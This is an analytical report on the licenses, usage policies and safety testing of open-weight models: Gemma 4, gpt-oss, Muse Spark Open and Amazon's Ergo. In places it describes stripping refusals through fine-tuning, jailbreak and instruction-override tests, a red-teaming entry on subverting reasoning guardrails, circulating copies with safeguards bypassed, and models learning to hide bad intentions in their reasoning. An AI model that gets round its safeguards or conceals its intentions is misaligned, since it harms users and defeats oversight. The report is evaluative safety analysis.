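Google announced the new license on its open-source blog in *Gemma 4* (2026), giving autonomy, control and clarity as its reasons. Google said developers would be free to build on the models however they saw fit and could run them privately on their own machines. Because developers already knew Apache 2.0, they would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

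The move to Apache 2.0 had little to do with control, since people could already run Gemma 3 on their own machines. The old terms also allowed modification, although they restricted what users could do with the result. Clarity is the most convincing reason for the change, and by citing it Google comes close to admitting that its own terms had been a nuisance. The announcement does not mention misuse or whether the old restrictions ever prevented it.

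Competition probably also influenced Google's switch to Apache 2.0. TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License* notes that Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models already used the same license. A developer choosing between models of similar quality could avoid a legal review by picking Qwen or Mistral.

Google still restricts the use of some of its models. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of models for medical developers, opens with nearly the same bans as the Gemma policy. Google may think restrictions are worth the trouble in medicine, where mistakes can injure patients and most customers already expect paperwork.

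### Whom the old terms deterred

The main complaint about the old terms was that they made commercial use legally risky. TechWyse, a marketing agency, writes that the change removes "the legal friction that previously made Gemma difficult to deploy commercially". It mentions the banned uses, Google's right to end a user's access and the fear that Google might change the terms. It also wrongly claims that developers gained commercial rights they had lacked, though the old terms did not prohibit commercial use. TechWyse names no company that rejected Gemma and no lawyer who advised against it, so it is weak evidence that the terms drove customers away.

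The clauses make the complaint believable. A corporate lawyer would have had to assess a policy that Google could rewrite, vague bans on lawful work, a duty to change customer contracts and the possible loss of a fine-tuned model. Many companies approve standard software licenses in advance and send anything else to the legal department. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licenses, classifies Google's policy as "Proprietary Free", meaning the software costs nothing but is not open source. An engineer whose employer allowed only open-source licenses would have needed permission to use Gemma 3, even to summarize meeting notes.

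However, the terms did not deter everyone. Farabet and Warkentin (2025) reported in *Introducing Gemma 3* that Gemma had more than 100 million downloads and 60,000 variants in its first year. By the Gemma 4 launch, Google counted more than 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants, all from models under the old terms. The users included AI Singapore, a Bulgarian research institute and a project to automate state licensing in Ukraine. Download counts don't show how many companies stayed away, and one developer can account for many downloads. Still, this adoption shows that the custom terms did not make Gemma unusable for serious organizations.

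There is less reason to think the terms deterred people who wanted to do harm. In March 2025 Google wrote in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that it had yet to receive any reports of malicious use of Gemma. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because Google mostly relied on others to report misuse. A scammer worried about the license could also have switched to a Mistral model under Apache 2.0 and lost very little. The old terms probably put off some cautious, law-abiding companies, but nobody has published a count.

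### Safety work before and after

If Google had been relying on the restrictions to limit misuse, it should have done more technical safety work when it removed them. Readers can compare the Gemma 3 report and model card with Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

| Safety measure | Gemma 3 (use restrictions) | Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Child sexual abuse material, some personal data, unsafe or low-quality content | Same categories |
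| Safety post-training | Training on example answers and human feedback | Similar approach, fewer details |
| Tests against content policies | Hostile prompts with human raters, red teams, separate release tests | Automated and human tests, fewer details |
| Published result | Few violations, no rates | Few violations, no rates |
| Test of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction | Multiple-choice questions, "low" knowledge | None reported |
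| Worst-case fine-tuning test | None reported | None reported |
| New companion classifier | ShieldGemma 2, for images | None announced |

Data filtering seems to have stayed the same, since Google describes it in almost identical words in the two model cards. Google doesn't disclose how much material it removed from either training set, and neither card mentions filtering out texts on dangerous pathogens or chemical weapons. For Gemma 4, Google also removed unsafe and toxic answers from the post-training data and added examples that encourage the model to hedge or refuse when it might otherwise invent facts. Those examples are relevant to Blackburn's complaint, but Google published no test of whether the model makes false accusations.

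Google trained Gemma 4 to avoid a slightly shorter list of content than Gemma 3. The newer list omits personal information that could lead to harm and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, although Google still filtered personal information out of Gemma 4's training data. Both lists include child sexual exploitation, hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous instructions.

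Google reports "major improvements" for Gemma 4 over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. It tested the models without outside filters, which is the right way to test weights that people may run on their own. But it made nearly the same claim about Gemma 3, and it published no violation rates for either generation. The improvement may well be real, but readers cannot tell how large it is.

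Google disclosed much less about its testing of Gemma 4 than of Gemma 3. For Gemma 3, it described tests by a team separate from the model's developers, using prompts the developers never saw. The results went to an internal safety council as part of the decision to release the model. Google also acknowledged that it had tested only in English. For Gemma 4, it wrote that the models went through "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, its proprietary model. That could mean more testing than Gemma 3 received, since Gemini is Google's flagship, but it gives outsiders less to check.

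The missing weapons test is the most worrying change. Google had tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards because the model had become better at science and mathematics. By Google's 2025 reasoning, there was more reason to test Gemma 4, which improved far more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3%, up from 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model. The rating on competitive programming problems rose from 110 to 2,150. Some of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons before answering, but people who download the model get that mode too.

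Google may have run one and not published it. It may also have relied on tests of Gemini. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. This approach is sensible for measuring what a model knows but works less well for safeguards, because Google can monitor how people use Gemini but not how they use downloaded copies of Gemma.

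On the same day as Gemma 3, Google launched ShieldGemma 2, a companion classifier that checks images for dangerous, sexually explicit or violent content. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes tests on internal and external data. Developers can still use ShieldGemma 2, but Google announced no successor in the Gemma 4 report or model card. It pointed developers to its existing guidance on responsible use.

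Under "Misuse for malicious purposes", the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 model cards list the same measures: technical limitations, education for developers and users, and ways to report misuse. The Gemma 3 card also referred readers to the Prohibited Use Policy. Google deleted that sentence from the Gemma 4 card without replacing it. Google wrote in the Gemma 4 report that it would keep monitoring how people use its models, but Apache 2.0 doesn't let it terminate someone's license for running scams with Gemma 4.

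On this evidence, safety training stayed about the same after Google dropped the restrictions, and Google reported less testing. Nothing suggests that it did extra technical work to replace the terms. The simplest explanation is that Google had never relied much on them.

A single pair of releases can't establish that, especially since the models' abilities changed along with the license. Greater ability and the loss of the restrictions should both have led to more testing, so it is more striking that Google reported less. But other changes could have led to less testing. Google had argued that Gemma 3 would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger open models were already available. That argument still applied in June 2026, when seven open-weight entries from Chinese developers ranked above the largest Gemma 4 model on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers without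 knowing which model wrote them.

Google also became less open about matters unrelated to safety. Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, notes that the technical report came out on July 2, three months after the weights, and that Google no longer disclosed how much text it had trained the models on. The thinner safety section may be part of the same trend and unrelated to the license. Violation rates for both generations on the same prompts, along with the results of any weapons tests Google ran on Gemma 4, would largely settle whether its safety work declined or only its reporting did.

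## OpenAI's gpt-oss: Apache 2.0, a usage policy and testing before release

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 license on August 5, 2025, eight months before Google moved Gemma to the same license. Both are text-only models that reason before they answer. The larger one fits on a single data-center chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 GB. OpenAI put a usage policy alongside the license and published the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test on the larger model, neither of which Google did with Gemma 4.

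### What the usage policy requires

The policy is two sentences long, 33 words in total. In the first, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", with as much control as possible over how they use them. The second contains the only obligation, which in OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for the smaller model is "you agree to comply with all applicable law". The version for the larger model differs only in the model's name.

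The usage policy for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* has no list of prohibited uses. It allows any lawful use, and fraud and child sexual abuse material are prohibited because they are illegal. On the model's download page, the policy file is 201 bytes and the license is 11.4 kilobytes.

OpenAI does not seem to have spent much time on the usage policy. The smaller model's policy at first named the larger model, so under a literal reading, users agreed to nothing about the model they had downloaded. Two Hugging Face accounts, dkundel-openai and Enes, later corrected this in *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*.

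### Comparison with longer policies

Klyman counted 44 restrictions in Meta's policy in 2024, while the gpt-oss policy has one. OpenAI's policy for its hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT, is much closer to Meta's.

| | gpt-oss | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 and earlier | OpenAI's hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal uses | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Military, national security or intelligence work | Not mentioned | Prohibited | Not mentioned | Only with OpenAI's approval |
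| Getting around safety measures | Not mentioned | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Stated penalty | None | Termination of the license | Termination of the license | Loss of access |

The hosted policy prohibits, among other things, building facial recognition databases without people's consent and automating high-stakes medical, legal or financial decisions without human review, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*. Users who break the rules may lose access but can appeal. OpenAI also writes the policy into its customer contracts. For instance, its *Education terms* incorporate the policy by reference, so a teacher who accepts the terms also accepts the policy.

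The difference matters most for uses that are lawful but controversial. An intelligence agency needs OpenAI's approval to use a hosted model but can download gpt-oss without asking anyone. If the military chatbot ChatBIT had been built on gpt-oss, it would not have breached the policy unless it broke an applicable law. Training the refusals out of gpt-oss doesn't breach the policy either.

The long policy probably doesn't cover gpt-oss, because OpenAI's help page refers throughout to a separate gpt-oss usage policy, which would be pointless if the longer one applied. But the October 29 changelog entry in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) describes a universal set of policies "across OpenAI products and services", and gpt-oss is arguably an OpenAI product. The help page also invites people to report gpt-oss content that "violates our policies" without specifying which policies. It doesn't explain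 what OpenAI would do about a report on a copy that someone runs at home.

Unlike the open developers whose long lists Klyman surveyed, OpenAI kept its detailed rules for the service where it can cut people off.

### A permissive license with a policy attached

Apache 2.0 puts no limits on use, but OpenAI writes on its help page that the license allows broad use, modification and redistribution "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". If that phrase is legally accurate, gpt-oss does not have a purely permissive license. OpenAI's documents state the terms differently. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models as available under the license "and our gpt-oss usage policy", while the opening of *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions only "the flexible Apache 2.0 license".

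The words "subject to" suggest that the policy is a condition of the license. On that reading, a user who breaks the law with gpt-oss loses the right to copy and modify it, and OpenAI could sue for copyright infringement. As the rights holder, OpenAI could have offered the weights on such terms. But the license file doesn't fit this reading well. Apache 2.0 makes its grants subject to its own terms, which it defines as sections 1 through 9, and none of those sections refers to a usage policy. A user who relied on the license could fairly object that OpenAI had tried to add a condition on a help page. Courts also tend to read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them.

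The policy could instead be a separate contract. Its wording fits this reading better, because "you agree" expresses a promise. A user who broke the law would then be liable to OpenAI for breaking that promise but would keep the license. OpenAI would have to prove that the user had agreed to the policy, which is difficult if the user never opened the file. It would also have to prove its losses, because the policy includes no penalty or indemnity.

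Some users may never have had the chance to read the usage policy. In *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, Kenan023214 removed the file from a modified copy of the smaller model on Hugging Face, so people who download that copy don't receive it. The removal probably didn't breach the policy or the license. The policy doesn't require redistributors to pass it on, and Apache 2.0 requires them to keep copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, but a usage policy isn't one of these.

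The policy may instead be only a statement of intent. Its first sentence clearly is one, and its second asks users to do what the law already requires. It seems most likely that OpenAI published the file to have something to point to if a journalist asked about misuse, while keeping the appeal of a standard license. Legally, the policy could also plausibly be a separate contract, though a weak one. The hardest reading to defend is that it is a condition of the license.

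In most cases the choice of reading changes very little, because a fraudster is breaking the law whether or not they also broke a promise to OpenAI. It could matter in a few situations:

- A company runs a customer-service bot on gpt-oss and violates a data-protection rule. If the policy is a condition of the license, the company may have lost its right to the model over an offense that had little to do with AI.
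- A dissident uses gpt-oss to write articles that their government has banned. They have broken applicable law, and so perhaps the policy, while doing what OpenAI presumably means by using its tools "democratically".
- As with the old Gemma terms, an employer that allows only open-source licenses might hesitate. The open source definition rules out "discrimination against fields of endeavor", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

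The European Open Source AI Index (2025), an outside catalog, lists gpt-oss under an ordinary Apache 2.0 license that covers only the weights. OpenAI's usage policy is so short that most companies have little to worry about.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model, to remove harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, with a focus on hazardous biology. It also roughly halved the share of several biology-related datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). That paper, by OpenAI staff, is the main account of the worst-case tests.

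To see whether halving the data had affected gpt-oss's performance on biology, they compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort the result. The two models did about equally well, so halving the data had not made gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology.

This result is disappointing for data filtering, but it is narrow because the experiment tested only the halving of biology data, not the weapons filters. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did might get further than they had. More hopefully, they suggest that if the extra biology data did so little for o4-mini, an attacker may not gain much by adding more of it to gpt-oss.

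### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI's safety post-training used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The model is stricter than the usage policy. For example, OpenAI trained it to refuse hateful content, much of which is legal in the United States. Most of OpenAI's detailed rules for gpt-oss are therefore in the model's training rather than in the legal documents.

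Both gpt-oss models gave safe answers almost every time on OpenAI's standard test of requests for prohibited content. The company's other recent models did too, and OpenAI considers the test too easy to be informative. A harder test uses longer conversations that resemble real use. The scores below, from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, are the percentage of answers that were not unsafe.

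| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Self-harm intent | 95.0 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Harassment and threats | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 63.3 |
| Nonviolent crime | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 57.3 |

Of the 11 categories in the full test, the larger gpt-oss model beat o4-mini in nine, tied in one and lost in one. It still gave an unsafe answer to nearly a third of the requests about nonviolent crime. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. OpenAI made these figures public, but comparable figures for Llama 4 and Gemma 4 are not available to readers.

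The larger model also withstood at least 97.9% of known jailbreaks, prompts that attackers write to get around refusals. It was weaker at following a deployer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, users tried to trick the model into granting access that its instructions prohibited. The larger model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. A company that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss can therefore rely less on written instructions to the model and may need extra filters or fine-tuning.

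OpenAI did not train the models' written reasoning to look safe, because models trained that way can learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. The reasoning can therefore contain material that the final answer would leave out, and OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

### The worst-case fine-tuning tests

These refusals don't protect against someone who removes them, so Wallace and colleagues set out to measure what a capable attacker could get from the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

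OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning it kept its general abilities. They then made two specialized versions with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They trained the biology version on relevant questions and on searching the web, and the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release either version.

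They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted o3 to judge absolute danger, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. They also compared them with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, as a baseline for what attackers could already download.

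The table gives the biology results for the fine-tuned model.

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Above the experts' 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
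| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Below the experts' 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Below the strong-expert mark of 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model scored above experts at answering written questions but below them at working out why an experiment had failed. The first result is more worrying, since the released model scored zero on that test only because it refused to answer.

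SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek with web access.

The cyber training achieved much less. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of the five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice did not fix. The original model never refused a task in these tests, so removing its refusals could not help either. These results date from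 August 2025 and don't show what newer open-weight models can do.

### Outside reviewers and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in lab protocols, and built the test with unpublished protocols so that the model could not have seen the answers online.

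OpenAI listed the three urgent recommendations it rejected and explained why. One was to drop the published-protocol test from its danger threshold, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it had no replacement. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts on this test, so keeping it made the "High" threshold harder to reach. But the unpublished-protocol test also indicated that the model was below "High", so keeping the published-protocol test probably didn't change the outcome.

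OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI ran the tests while it could still withhold the weights. It set the threshold, did most of the testing and made the final judgment. The reviewers could criticize the method but had no vote on the release.

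### The red-teaming challenge

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a $500,000 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*, the company wanted researchers and hobbyists to look for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), in *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, list ten prizes of $50,000 and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. They report 5,555 entrants but only 207 submissions.

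One team studied the kind of safety training that OpenAI had used. Its entry, "Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails", investigated systemic weaknesses in safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning. The entry finished in the top 20 of more than 600, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from MCML, a machine learning center in Munich.

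Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest ran alongside a rapid product release. The timing limited what the contest could achieve, because participants were looking for flaws in weights that thousands of people were already downloading. The findings can help with later models and with the filters that companies put around this one. A contest before the release might have done more, but OpenAI would have had to give the weights to thousands of strangers or run the model on its own servers.

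### How much the tests prove

Much of the paper's reassurance is that gpt-oss added little danger, because people could already download models that were nearly as capable. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally stronger. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced the field significantly. The same model would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier. If every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last.

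Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They reply that gpt-oss passed on both counts, since it also stayed below "High". They add that they fine-tuned only their own model, so the comparison probably understated what the competitors could do and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. This is a good answer for this release, but it depends heavily on o3, which OpenAI hosts, and the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can run privately.

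A second criticism is that users can undo refusal training after they download the model. OpenAI doesn't dispute this, and it removed the refusals in its own tests. It judged the resulting model acceptable to release, so its decision did not depend on them. The refusals still help everyone who uses gpt-oss unmodified, including companies that don't want their chatbots to produce abuse.

The tests may also have underestimated a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues list several limits, including small training sets, simple tools and no practice on real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's training system is better than most attackers', which could have led the tests to overestimate what those attackers can do. But OpenAI had a deadline, while attackers can keep the weights for years and apply methods that did not exist in 2025.

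The worst-case tests covered only biology and hacking, which is their most important gap for a comparison with licenses. Acceptable-use policies mostly concern more common harms, such as harassment, scams and disinformation, and OpenAI published no measure of how much a fine-tuned gpt-oss could help with those. Against these harms, it relied on refusals that users can remove and a policy that repeats the law. The fine-tuning tests were no substitute for a longer list of prohibitions, although such a list would probably not have stopped a scammer.

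### Later open-weight models

OpenAI has since released at least two more sets of open weights, both specialized tools. The first, gpt-oss-safeguard, came out in October 2025 in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model classifies text according to rules the deployer writes. A company can therefore use it to check messages against its own acceptable-use policy. The license is again Apache 2.0, and the help page that describes use of gpt-oss as "subject to" the usage policy covers these models too.

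The second is Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. Its model card from OpenAI (2026) is dated April 22. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, the model is also under Apache 2.0. The file list for OpenAI's *privacy-filter* contains no usage policy, although it contains no separate license file either. The model card has a section on misuse. Someone could use the model to collect personal details from stolen documents, but OpenAI apparently decided that guidance in the model card was enough.

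There is no sign of a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. The releases that OpenAI lists from September 22 to November 4, 2026 include several GPT-6 models but no open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a public letter defending open-weight AI, but OpenAI did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI's not signing isn't strong evidence of a change of policy, because Google didn't sign either, even though it had released Gemma 4 three months earlier.

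## Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo: custom licenses in late 2026

Google and OpenAI had settled on Apache 2.0 by the spring of 2026, but two of the largest American releases later that year came with licenses their developers had written. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15 under its Muse Model License, and Amazon published Ergo on December 1 under the Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License. The companies built both models for programming and agent work, in which a model carries out a long task on its own. Both licenses limit free commercial use, and Amazon's also includes an acceptable-use policy.

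### Two licenses from Meta

Meta had returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. It had previously seemed to be giving up on open releases while it tried to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change to the rising cost of running AI models and to businesses' desire for control over the models they use. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also promised an open-weight version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

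Apache 2.0 lets users rename Muse Glimmer. On Hugging Face, the uploader arpecious chose the name *Optime 30B* for a model whose page shows Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer. Llama 4's license, by contrast, required the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama". According to Muse Glimmer's model card, Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, so some of the larger model's ability was available without restrictions two months before Muse Spark Open came out.

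The one hint that Meta attached a condition comes from Baseten, a company that hosts models, which describes use of Muse Glimmer as "subject to its terms and usage policy". Meta may have published a usage policy alongside the license, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or Baseten may have been cautious.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer, although only 42 billion are active at a time. The license section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) is a single sentence describing "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". "Many" implies that some developers have to pay or ask first, but Meta doesn't explain which ones. The announcement doesn't mention prohibited uses either, so it leaves open whether the license has an acceptable-use policy like Llama's.

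Meta could have had two reasons for treating the models differently. A larger model can usually do more harm, which might justify stricter terms. It is also worth more to a hosting company, because many people can run a 30-billion-parameter model on their own machines, while most users of an 816-billion-parameter model will pay someone else to run it.

The announcement fits the commercial reason better. Meta discusses training and testing under a safety heading and commercial terms under a separate license heading, and neither section mentions the other's subject. This is only one blog post, and the license itself may do more.

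Meta chose not to release the weights of its strongest model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang referred to security and performance. If security was a large part of that decision, Meta did not think a license could deal with the problem.

### The safety work on Muse Spark Open

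Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because, it said, open weights "carry their own considerations". But in the same announcement, Meta recommends TorchTitan for tuning the model further, and a user could use it to train the model to stop refusing requests. The extra training mainly helps people who use the model as Meta released it, including the customers of hosting companies.

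Meta also tested the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, an internal set of rules about the most severe risks. It reported that the model met the thresholds for release and that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Meta included no scores in the announcement, but it refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) repeats the company's two main points, the extra training and the thresholds, without adding figures.

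Meta doesn't explain in the announcement what the extra training consisted of, or say whether anyone tested a copy whose refusals had been removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The second omission matters more, because if the model met the thresholds only by refusing dangerous requests, a retrained copy might not meet them.

The question is more pressing for this model because people can run it at home. Meta advertises that it works on two Apple Mac Studio computers, which can have up to 512 GB of memory each. This setup is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a company or a criminal group, and no hosting company would see the prompts. Meta supported several popular programs for running models at launch, including llama.cpp.

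### What Amazon prohibits

Ergo is larger still, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. The license is generous to most users, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI site. They may use the model commercially, fine-tune it, pass it on and sell it. They don't have to credit Amazon, but they must include the license with every copy, and the acceptable-use policy always applies. The license also prohibits using Ergo to reconstruct its training data.

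Amazon's Ergo license has no rule about training other models on Ergo's outputs, unlike the old Gemma terms and the Llama 2 license. It also doesn't specify a governing law or court. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg.

The acceptable-use policy is in the same document as the license. It has the usual bans, from fraud to attacks on other people's computer systems, and states that Ergo is not intended for people under 18.

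The first is a ban on deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. Like the similar ban in the Llama 4 policy, it is hard to reconcile with the permission to fine-tune, because fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals. But since the ban covers only deliberate circumvention, a company that trains Ergo on its own code and accidentally makes it refuse less often has probably not broken the rule.

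Amazon also states that it did not intend, design or evaluate Ergo for uses that count as high-risk under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, such as selecting job applicants. KIberblick takes this to mean that anyone who builds such a system bears the whole risk. On that reading, the statement is closer to a disclaimer than a ban, and a company could go ahead if it was willing to do its own testing.

Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to users for decisions with serious consequences in credit, medicine, employment or law. A hospital in Ohio could use Ergo to help prioritize patients if a doctor reviewed the results. A German employer ranking applicants would have to meet the same conditions, and would also be using the model for a purpose Amazon never tested.

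These duties are more practical than Google's old ban on automated decisions, which left lenders unsure whether they could use Gemma at all. A bank's lawyers will read Amazon's policy, and a person who checks rejected loan applications may catch some bad decisions. But Amazon has no obvious way to find out whether anyone is checking the rejections.

### Ergo's hosting clause

The hosting clause applies to a "Model as a Service business", Amazon's term for a company that lets third parties run or fine-tune models, control the inputs and receive the outputs. If the company's gross revenue passes $20 million in any 12-month period, it must sign a separate agreement with Amazon before offering Ergo or a customized version, according to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026).

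The limit applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. KIberblick points out that a large company selling access to a model as a sideline would easily exceed the limit.

Amazon exempts companies that use Ergo "as a component to power features" of their own product. An accounting software company with $500 million in revenue could put Ergo in its support chat without Amazon's permission, but a cloud company with $25 million in revenue would need a deal with Amazon to sell access to the same model. A coding assistant is harder to classify because the model is a component of the product, but customers write the prompts and receive the answers.

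Revenue limits vary widely. According to a Towards AI comparison cited by AI Founders, the hosting condition for GLM-5.3 starts at $10 billion in revenue, 500 times Amazon's figure. Liquid AI's *LFM License* bars companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue from any commercial use, whereas Amazon's limit applies only to hosting. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has no revenue limit.

| Model | Who is affected | Threshold |
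|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Any company | 700 million monthly users at release |
| Ergo | Companies that sell access to models | $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to models | $10 billion in revenue |
| Liquid AI's LFM models | Any commercial user | $10 million in annual revenue |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nobody | None |

Amazon sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, so it competes with the companies that need its permission. The list price is $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. AI Founders argues that no large independent host can undercut that price without first negotiating with Amazon.

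Smaller hosts can undercut Amazon, and at least one did so within days. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) counted nine providers on December 3, including Amazon. The cheapest, Inference.net, charged 10% less than Bedrock for both input and output. AI Founders quotes Julien Simon of The AI Realist, who calls the clause "a revenue gate, not a ban". AI Founders also describes most of the early outside hosts as small companies. It is not public whether any of the large hosts has signed with Amazon.

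European customers with strict data rules may be most affected by the clause. Bedrock doesn't offer EU-only processing for Ergo, and its global option can send requests to data centers anywhere in the world. A law firm whose contracts require EU processing would have to find a European host that is below the revenue limit or has a deal with Amazon, or run the model itself. AI Founders cites an estimate that the smallest official version fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which is a lot of hardware for a firm that spends a few thousand dollars a month on AI.

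### Copies without safeguards

On December 2, one day after the release, KIberblick reported that variants of Ergo with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face. The article doesn't name the variants, count their downloads, describe how well they work or report any response from Amazon. One short mention is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because Hugging Face already hosted thousands of other models labeled as having no safeguards.

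KIberblick writes that anyone who uses these variants violates the license. That is clearly true of the people who made them. A person who only downloads a finished copy could argue that someone else circumvented the safeguards. Amazon would have the stronger argument, because choosing a copy without safeguards is a fairly deliberate way of avoiding them.

Ergo's size currently limits who can use a copy that doesn't refuse requests. The smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200 chips, according to a guide that KIberblick cites. Llama.cpp, a program many hobbyists use, doesn't support Ergo. Most people who wanted such a copy would have to rent servers or find a host willing to run it, and either could leave records.

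That limit may not last long. The two Mac Studios that Meta promotes for Muse Spark Open have a terabyte of memory between them, enough to hold the smallest version of Ergo. Once someone writes the software, the main obstacle will be the price of the computers.

### What Amazon published about testing

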